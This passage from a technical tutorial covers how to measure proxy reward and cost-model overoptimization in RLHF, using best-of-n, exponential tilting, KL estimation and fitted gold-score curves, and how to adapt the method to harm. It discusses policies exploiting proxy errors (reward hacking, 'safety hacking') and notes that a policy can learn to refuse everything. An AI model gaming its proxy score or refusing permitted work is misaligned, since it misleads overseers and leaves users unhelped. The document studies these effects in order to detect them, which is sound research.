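Suppose a pool of four responses has costs of 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and −3.0, and all but the third are harmful by the gold measure. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimated harm rate is 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%. For n = 1, 3 and 4 it is 75%, 75% and 100%. This one pool gives a whole curve, with a turning point at n = 2, but the estimate at n = 4 depends on a single response. A real pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest, and the developer should average over many prompts.

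The weights can also be used to choose which responses people label. In a pool of 1,000, the 70 or so responses with the lowest harm scores carry 99% of the weight for n = 64, so people can skip most of the pool if only that value of n is of interest. Smaller values of n spread the weight over more responses.

### Exponential tilting

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while exponential tilting also uses their size. Tilting simulates KL-regularized training without any training. If the weight on the KL penalty is 1/β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(β × proxy score), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives this result in his textbook.

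A developer can approximate this policy by drawing a pool of S responses from the reference policy and reweighting them. Lower costs are better, so the sign is reversed:

w(i) = exp(−β · C(i)) / sum over the pool of exp(−β · C(j))

The gold score at pressure β is the weighted average of the pool's gold scores, and the KL divergence on the pool is the sum of w(i) · log(S · w(i)). At β = 0 all the weights are equal, so the divergence is zero. For the four costs above, β = 1 gives weights of about 1%, 2%, 28% and 69%, and a divergence of 0.64 nats.

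Aouad and colleagues tested both tilting and best-of-n on 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, and their main result held for both methods. That sample size limits the measurable divergence to log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. Near this limit, tilting puts nearly all the weight on one response per prompt, so it is reliable only well below the limit.

The two methods also distribute optimization pressure differently across prompts. Best-of-n draws the same number of samples for each prompt, whereas tilting with a single β moves the policy most where costs vary most and hardly at all where every response is a similar refusal. Stretching the cost scale changes the tilted policy but not best-of-n. Neither method can select a response outside the pool sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can produce such responses because it samples from the policy as it changes, so a cost model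 that shows no problems on the pool may still fail in training.

### Estimating KL during reinforcement learning

A trained policy has no formula for its divergence, so the developer has to estimate it from samples. The procedure is to draw responses from the current policy, run both the policy and the frozen reference policy over the same text, and record the log-probability that each assigns to every token. Then:

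KL ≈ average over responses of the sum over tokens of [log p(token | policy) − log p(token | reference)]

The sum for a single response is very noisy. In the earlier example, where training raised the refusal rate from 50% to 90% and the true divergence was 0.37 nats, a refusal contributes +0.59 and a compliant answer −1.61. The standard deviation is 0.66, nearly twice the divergence, so estimating the divergence with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 1,100 independent responses. A small batch can give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative.

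Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe a lower-variance estimator in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, using the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. The sum over all positions is an unbiased estimate that is never negative. They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the estimate's standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 around a divergence of 6.76 nats. An alternative that is popular in training libraries did far worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

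Training code may log a figure that differs from the true divergence. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, and its own training code sets negative estimates to zero for stability. Setting each response's negative estimate to zero in the refusal example would raise the average from 0.37 to 0.53 nats. It is safer to recompute the divergence from saved checkpoints, on the same prompts used to measure the harm rate.

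Direction matters too, since KL divergence is not symmetric. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) compared GPT-3 with a version fine-tuned on human summaries, using 2,000 samples from each model. The divergence was 0.55 nats with samples from the fine-tuned model and 0.12 with samples from the original. For best-of-64, the bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give 3.17 nats in the usual direction, which samples from the optimized policy, and up to 58.8 in the other. Results are comparable only if they all use samples from the optimized policy.

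### Steps, penalty weights and the square root of KL

Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as Gao and colleagues observed. Bai and colleagues explain why. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on it, and the leading term is the square of the change. If a policy's refusal rate moves from 50% to 55%, the divergence is 0.005 nats; if it moves to 60%, twice as far, the divergence is 0.020 nats, four times as much. When each step moves the policy about equally far in about the same direction, the total change is proportional to the number of steps, so the divergence is proportional to the square of that number.

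The proxy score, by contrast, usually changes in proportion to a small change in the policy, because nobody has yet optimized the reference policy for it, so it should be roughly linear in √KL. Bai and colleagues found this pattern through most of their training runs, and Gao and colleagues fitted their curves in √KL for related reasons.

With a KL penalty, the number of training steps no longer reliably indicates divergence, which may level off or may overshoot and then fall. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plotted reward against KL for ordinary RLHF and found a hook-shaped curve, because the policy moved too far and then came partway back as it converged. The same KL value can then correspond to two different policies.

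The penalty weight is a poor axis by itself. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two runs shared a starting policy and a reward model, and halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the final divergence from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. Two other runs at 0.05, with different models, ended at 14.0 and 18.0 nats. Some training code adjusts the weight during the run to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, so no single weight describes such a run. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, drops the penalty, so there is no weight to plot. A frozen copy of the starting model is enough to measure the divergence in all these cases.

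Sweeping the weight is still a good way to produce policies at different divergences, provided the plot shows the divergence each run reached. Several runs per setting help. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) swept the weight and found that reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to training noise.

### Why KL cannot compare methods

KL divergence is a usable measure of optimization pressure within one method but not across methods, because a policy can move away from the reference policy in ways that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and the other half with "Certainly", and training produces a policy that always opens with "Certainly". This change adds 0.69 nats of KL and doesn't affect anyone's safety. Raising the share of harmful responses from 1% to 5% adds only 0.04 nats if nothing else about the responses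 changes.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to start lowering it. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last and keeps the incidental changes that have accumulated. Plotting both methods against KL would make reinforcement learning look safer because its gold score peaks at a higher KL, but more of that KL may come from changes that don't affect the score.

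The alternative is to plot the gold score against the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues did this, the curves for the two methods became much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold score. For harm, the horizontal axis would show average proxy cost, falling from left to right, and the vertical axis would show the gold harm rate. Developers could then see how much real harm remains at a given proxy cost. The comparison is valid only if the same cost model scores every policy on the same prompts, because a cost of −3 from one model may not mean the same as −3 from another.

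### Pressure under a cost limit

Constrained training of the *Safe RLHF* kind complicates every one of these axes. Because the Lagrange multiplier λ keeps adjusting to the average cost, the pressure on cost goes up and down while the step count only goes up. Here is an invented run with a limit of 0 and the update rule from *Safe RLHF*, with a step size of 0.04:

| Step | Average proxy cost | λ | KL (nats) |
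|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 40 | +0.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

Measured in steps, the policy at step 40 has been under pressure four times as long as at step 10, yet its proxy cost is the same. Since step 20, training has mostly traded a higher proxy cost for more helpfulness. If the gold harm rate rose between steps 20 and 40, the weaker constraint could explain it. The rise would not be overoptimization, since the proxy cost rose too.

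KL alone is no better, because it combines policy changes made for helpfulness with those made for safety. The multiplier alone reflects past violations as well as present ones, and its size depends on the scales of the reward and the cost. The plot of gold score against proxy score also loses its usefulness late in a run, when the constraint holds the average cost near the limit and checkpoints with quite different policies have nearly the same proxy score.

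A developer should therefore log the step, KL divergence, multiplier λ, average proxy cost and average reward at every checkpoint. The developer can then pick out stretches of training in which λ was high and the proxy cost was falling, and compare gold harm rates within them.

Sweeping the cost limit gives a cleaner axis. The developer trains several policies that differ only in their limits, such as +2, 0, −2, −4 and −6, lets the cost and the multiplier λ settle in each run, and plots the gold harm rate against the proxy cost reached. Each lower limit puts more optimization pressure on the cost model. If the gold harm rate stops falling between −2 and −4, the lower limit is reducing the proxy cost without reducing harm. A run whose cost settles well below its limit should not count as a separate point, because λ will have shrunk toward zero and the limit will have exerted almost no pressure.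 The two limits in *Safe RLHF*, 0 and −3, are not a sweep because the cost model also changed between rounds.

A pool of reference responses can preview the results with much less compute than training five policies. For each limit, the preview keeps only the responses whose learned harm score is below it and measures the gold harm rate among them. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence of such a policy on a prompt is minus the natural logarithm of the share of responses that pass, so a limit that 5% of responses meet gives a divergence of 3.0 nats. Unlike constrained training, which limits only the average score, this preview applies the limit to every response.

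### Spacing the checkpoints

Gold labels are expensive, so a developer can score only some checkpoints. Because the proxy score is roughly linear in √KL, it should change by roughly equal amounts between checkpoints evenly spaced in √KL. Even spacing in KL would leave too few points early on, when the policy changes fastest per nat.

For k checkpoints up to a maximum divergence K, the targets are K · (j/k)², with j from 1 to k. With five checkpoints and a maximum of 10 nats, these are 0.4, 1.6, 3.6, 6.4 and 10 nats, plus the reference policy at zero. For best-of-n, the formula gives matching values of n of about 3, 12, 100, 1,600 and 60,000.

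Nobody knows in advance which training step will reach each target divergence. The developer can save checkpoints often, estimate their divergences afterwards, and send only those nearest the targets for gold scoring. If the divergence overshoots and returns, the schedule should include a checkpoint from each side of the peak. In constrained training, it should also include the points where λ peaks and where the average cost crosses the limit, even if they fall between targets.

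## The experiment with an artificial gold model, and the curves it gives

The practice of using a large gold model in place of human raters comes from a 2022 study of general instruction-following by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. None of its results concern harm, but most later measurements of overoptimization copy its design, and several reuse its formulas.

### How the experiment works

The gold model was a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers. Most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters.

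The researchers sampled pairs of responses from the policy, scored both with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, however small the difference. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10% to check the proxies. They also tried drawing the labels at random, with the higher-scoring response more likely to be preferred, but the results were noisier.

They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. The training data included only which response won each comparison, not the gold scores. They left out two even smaller proxies, which did little better than chance.

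Next they optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. At each level of optimization, they scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

Finally, the researchers put the scores on a common scale. They shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted win probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible. They did this after the experiments, so it could not affect which responses best-of-n selected.

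Scores for a single prompt jump around, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts. In one example from the paper, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model was wrong to score the pothole above the sponge, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

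### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote d for √KL and found that a different formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimization bends the curve downward. Both values depend on the proxy and the method.

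The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new points accurately.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve barely changed. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grew roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict them.

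### Where the curves turn

The turning point is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n, the gold score is αd − βd² and its slope is α − 2βd, so:

turning point: d = α/(2β), or KL = α²/(4β²)

The gold score reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at the turning point, d = α/(2β). (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the turning point.

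For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β, so:

turning point: d = exp(α/β − 1), or KL = exp(2α/β − 2)

At the turning point, the gold score is β times d. The score returns to its starting value when d = exp(α/β), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the turning point.

The table shows an invented example in which α = 1 for both methods, and β is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Gold scores are in standard deviations above the starting policy.

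| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 4.5 | – | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6 | – | 1.70 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.79 |

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 4 nats (n ≈ 147) and returns to its starting value at 16 nats. Nobody would see the full return, because reaching 16 nats takes about 24 million samples per prompt. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks near 20 nats and then falls slowly.

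Both curves are flat near the top, so the turning point is hard to locate. In the best-of-n example, any n from about 29 to 1,100 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain. In the reinforcement learning formula, the turning point is also very sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on α/β. If the true β is 10% higher or lower than 0.4, the turning point moves from 20 nats to 13 or 35, respectively. The same error in the best-of-n example moves it only from 4 nats to 3.3 or 4.9.

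### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much extra gold score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its errors are no longer random noise. They attribute the shortfall in α to noise, and β mostly to these unfamiliar responses.

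Theory supports a formula of this shape near the start of the curve, but near the turning point the only support is experimental. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves that under exponential tilting, the gain in quality is approximately A√KL + B·KL when the divergence is small. With A = α and B = −β, this is the best-of-n formula. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold, times the standard deviation of the gold scores, so if the gold scores are standardized, A = 1 means a correlation of about 0.71. Choi and colleagues tested the approximation only up to 0.10 nats, and they warn that a negative B shows that gains are starting to level off but doesn't predict a decline.

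With some proxies, the gold score never declines. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gold score of best-of-n can fall only if, somewhere in the proxy's ranking, a higher rank goes with a lower average gold score. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. The gold score keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed. But if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are more common, the highest proxy scores eventually come from mistakes and the gold score falls back to its starting average.

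Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task with checkable answers. Only one, a reward model judging code, showed a statistically supported rise and then fall in accuracy. Accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy on the same coding task as soon as n exceeded 1. But each prompt had only 32 responses, which limits the pressure to 2.5 nats. Some declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments appeared only at much higher pressure, so the 65 combinations are poor evidence that declines are rare in general.

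### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, and only β fell as proxies grew. The turning point depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves it a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the turning point from 20 nats to 41.

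More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but the coefficients did not follow a simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

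The researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop at a lower KL. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds elsewhere, a developer can use the penalty to stop near the peak gold score but not to raise that peak.

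Retraining the proxy should help more, at least on paper. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives a final gold score of:

d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, three stages would raise the gold score at d = 4.5 from about 1.8 to about 3.8. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

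### How much pressure a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues took up that question in September 2026. Their law states that the best achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

The argument treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of n such draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and selecting it costs about log n nats. A budget of K nats therefore buys a gain of about σ√(2K). To show that no other policy does better, Aouad and colleagues prove that for any positive number t:

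gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they give no information about any other response. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the developer is in effect choosing the best of at most about 2pM responses. Together, the two limits give:

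gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this upper bound when both budgets are large. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, rank them completely and pick the best relevant one. The factor arises because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. With σ = 1 and p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

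In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each gold score given the comparisons, so the expected gold score always rises with the expected proxy score and there is no downturn. This is not guaranteed when the proxy is a trained neural network. The law therefore describes how high the gold score can peak, but not how far it falls afterward.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models of three sizes as proxies, using labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 training prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them about coding. For each prompt, they sampled 600 responses from a four-billion-parameter policy and grouped them into 300 pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies of each size on different amounts of data, adding prompts to increase M from 600 to 300,000.

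For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n or tilting reached on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They then fitted these peak scores with a straight line in √log M, log M, √M or M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak scores that each line explains, for four of the ten settings. Exact labels always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Noisy labels are drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differ from the exact labels.

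| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. Distinguishing √log M from log M is much harder because the two are almost linearly related over this range of M, with an R² of about 0.998. Results for the smallest proxies did not distinguish them, but results for the larger proxies with exact labels fit √log M better by a statistically significant margin.

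Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that the KL budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget gives up possible gains, while a larger one risks letting the policy exploit the proxy. If p were 1, the budget would be about 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. In practice nobody knows p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one. A developer who has measured the turning point with one dataset and then collects ten times as much data could try a budget about 1 to 2 nats higher. The lower figure comes from the policy the researchers construct, and the higher one from their upper bound.

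They did not test this rule directly, because they fitted the height of the peak and not its location. Best-of-8,192 also reaches only 8.0 nats, so they could not have observed a peak beyond that. They also did not train any policies by reinforcement learning.

### Noisy labels, other models and direct training

Gao and colleagues' labels always agreed with the gold model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, to match typical disagreement among annotators. They used open models: a seven-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their curves resembled Gao and colleagues', but without the noise they found the decline in gold score under best-of-n difficult to see, even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. A developer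 who tests a proxy trained on unrealistically clean labels may therefore overestimate how far it can safely be optimized.

Flipping a fixed share of labels is harsher than drawing them from the Bradley–Terry model, as Aouad and colleagues did, because the flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. Bradley–Terry noise falls mostly on pairs with similar gold scores. Real annotators probably make both kinds of error.

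The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. DPO makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the reference policy. As KL increased, the policy's win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined earliest, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

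Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in √KL but don't show which formula is right. Each win rate came from 256 prompts and had a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between curves could be noise. *RePO* (2025) applies the same formula to a newer direct method, with the policy's average margin between preferred and rejected responses on the horizontal axis instead of KL.

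The pattern persists with more recent, much larger gold models. *APLOT* (2025) used a gold model with 27 billion parameters and proxies with 8 billion. Several standard proxies leveled off or declined beyond about 2 nats of best-of-n, while the paper's proposed proxy kept improving up to the limit of 5 nats.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge and proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During training, a proxy judge picked the better of two fresh stories from the current policy, and DPO trained the policy on that choice. When the proxy judges reasoned before answering, larger policies peaked sooner. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460, while those with 4 and 8 billion peaked at about steps 320 and 130. Gao and colleagues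 found the same turning point in KL for both their policies, which is consistent with this result because a larger policy may cover the same KL in fewer steps.

The same study illustrates how much results can depend on the gold model. In seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge rated policies higher when their proxy judges answered without reasoning first. When Raychev and colleagues showed stories from two of these settings to a different judge, it preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the gold judge rated most highly began with the same line.

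### Fitting the curve

A developer should plot the data before fitting either formula. Dividing each gold score by d turns the best-of-n formula into α − βd, which is a straight line when plotted against d, and the reinforcement learning formula into α − β log d, which is a straight line when plotted against log d. If the points curve in both plots, neither formula suits the data. The fit should use the original gold scores, since dividing by a small d magnifies the noise.

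Points at low KL are not enough to determine which formula is right. Suppose the true curve is the best-of-n example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the developer has exact gold scores at 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4 nats. Fitting the reinforcement learning formula to these points gives α = 0.73 and β = 0.32, and the fitted curve is within 0.04 standard deviations of every point. But its turning point is at 13.6 nats, while the true one is at 4. At 16 nats, the fitted curve predicts a gain of 1.2 standard deviations, when the true gain is zero.

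The remedy is to hold out the points with the highest KL, fit each candidate formula to the rest, and compare each formula's predictions with the held-out points. Gao and colleagues did this for both of their formulas. The candidates should include a curve that rises and levels off without falling, because both of their formulas eventually turn down whenever β is positive, and fitting them to a plateau gives a false turning point. After choosing a formula, the developer can refit it to all the points.

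The next step is to repeat the experiment with several proxies trained from different random seeds. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data and found that only some of their curves declined under best-of-n. The curve for the proxy with the worst validation loss did not decline, so validation loss would not have identified the fragile proxies. Averaging such curves can produce a plateau that describes none of the proxies, so a plot should show each seed as well as the average.

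Reinforcement learning runs reach different KL values at the same step, so they are awkward to average. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes interpolating each run's gold scores onto a fixed grid of KL values, then bootstrapping an interval at each value. Bootstrapping means repeatedly resampling the runs with replacement and seeing how much the result varies. Three runs give only 10 different samples, compared with 126 for five, so an interval from three runs will be crude.

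The turning point needs an interval of its own, which the developer can also get by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, and a new sample of seeds.
2. Refit α and β and calculate the turning point. If β is zero or negative, record that there is none.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results, counting "no turning point" as infinitely high.

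If more than 2.5% of the samples have no turning point, the interval has no upper end, and the developer can report only that the turning point lies above some value. An interval that extends past the highest KL in the experiment depends on the formula holding at KL values where nobody has tested it. Leaving the seeds out of the first step makes the interval too narrow. Raychev and colleagues note this limit in their own intervals, which account for variation from sampling comparisons but not from retraining the models.

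The developer can check whether the gold score fell at all without a formula, by putting an interval on the drop from the highest observed gold score to the score at the greatest pressure. An ordinary interval would exaggerate the evidence for a drop, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly high by luck. Gui and colleagues used a simultaneous interval, which allows for every place where the peak could have been. When one reward model judged mathematics answers without seeing the questions, accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. When the same model saw the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then fell by 0.5 points, with an interval of −1.2 to 2.2, so there was no evidence of a real decline.

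A gold score that is still rising at the end of the experiment may later stop rising. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/n of the proxy's ranking. If a proxy is badly wrong only about the 0.1% of responses it ranks highest, best-of-64 selects one of them 6% of the time and best-of-1,000 selects one 63% of the time.

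## What must change when the score measures harm

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full artificial-gold experiment for harm. It would require a gold cost model trained on harm labels, a smaller proxy cost model, and scores from both at a range of KL divergences. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) comes close, with a gold model trained partly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but that model gives a single score for general preference.

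*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that draws N responses, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. The system returned unsafe responses more often as N grew, mainly because unsafe responses that had passed the filter became more likely to have a higher reward than every safe one. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe responses that pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. But the system selects for high reward and uses the safety model only as a filter with a fixed threshold, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy pushes the harm score itself down.

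We can answer that question with Gao and colleagues' design if we change parts of it, starting with how it puts the proxy and gold scores on a common scale.

### Keeping the zero point

Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. This is harmless with a reward model, but with a cost model it means zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful. Suppose the starting policy has an average cost of +2.0 and the trained policy +0.5. After the shift, the averages are 0 and −1.5, so the trained policy appears safe on average when its cost is still on the harmful side of the original boundary.

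Comparing the raw scores doesn't work either, because two cost models can have the same zero point but different scales. The classification terms in Dai and colleagues' loss are the same as the loss in logistic regression, so they push σ(C) toward the probability that a response is harmful. The pairwise term pulls σ(C) away from that probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a competing cost model, argues that the pairwise term makes the model give one of two responses a higher cost even when both are harmless. The paper also describes responses that the cost model penalized heavily for containing certain words or phrases, regardless of context.

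The alternative is to convert each model's score into a probability of harm:

P(harmful) = σ(a + b · C)

The developer fits a and b separately for the proxy and the gold model, by logistic regression on human-labeled responses held out from both models. The value of b sets the scale, and C = −a/b corresponds to a 50% chance of harm. If σ(C) is already accurate, the fit gives a = 0 and b = 1.

For example, suppose the fit gives a = 0.4 and b = 1.2 for the proxy, and a = −0.5 and b = 0.6 for the gold model. A response has a proxy cost of −2 and a gold cost of −1. Both costs are below zero, but the probability of harm is 12% under the proxy and 25% under the gold model.

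The harm rate at a checkpoint is the average of these probabilities over all responses. Counting only the responses above 50% would be misleading. If each of 100 responses has a 10% chance of being harmful, about ten are harmful, but the count would be zero. Averaging probabilities also stops a few very low costs from canceling out a harmful response, as they can when costs are averaged.

After fitting the two maps, the developer must freeze them. Logistic regression makes the average predicted probability equal the observed harm rate on the data used for fitting, so refitting the proxy's map at each checkpoint would correct for the proxy's new errors and make the gap disappear. The gold model's map has to stay accurate throughout training, which is one more reason for people to audit responses from late in training.

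The choice of calibration responses matters too:

- **They should include benign prompts.** *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) describes a harm scorer that learned only from red-teaming questions and then marked answers to harmless instructions as harmful. Adding ordinary helpful conversations to its training data fixed this.
- **They should reflect how common harm is.** If half the labeled responses are harmful but only 10% of the policy's responses are, the fitted a will be too high by log 9, or 2.2. A response with a 10% chance of harm would then appear to have a 50% chance. Weighting the labeled responses back to their true shares corrects this.
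- **There should be many of them.** Lee and colleagues used 100 labeled items to choose the confidence level above which they would trust their judge. When the judge's vendor released a new version, one or two of those items would have been enough to move the level from 0.93 to 0.86.

A well-calibrated judge can still miss harmful responses. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Lee and colleagues' commercial judge had an error of only 0.014 on a human-labeled test set, compared with 0.049 and 0.056 for two guard classifiers. But the commercial judge confidently passed about one in nine harmful responses.

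### Harm has a floor

A refusal scores well on nearly every prompt when the score measures harm, whereas no single response does so in general instruction-following. A policy under heavy pressure to lower its harm score can therefore learn to refuse everything. The proxy and gold scores will then both correctly indicate that the responses are safe, and the gold curve will fall to about zero and may never turn upward, however strong the training pressure. Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help.

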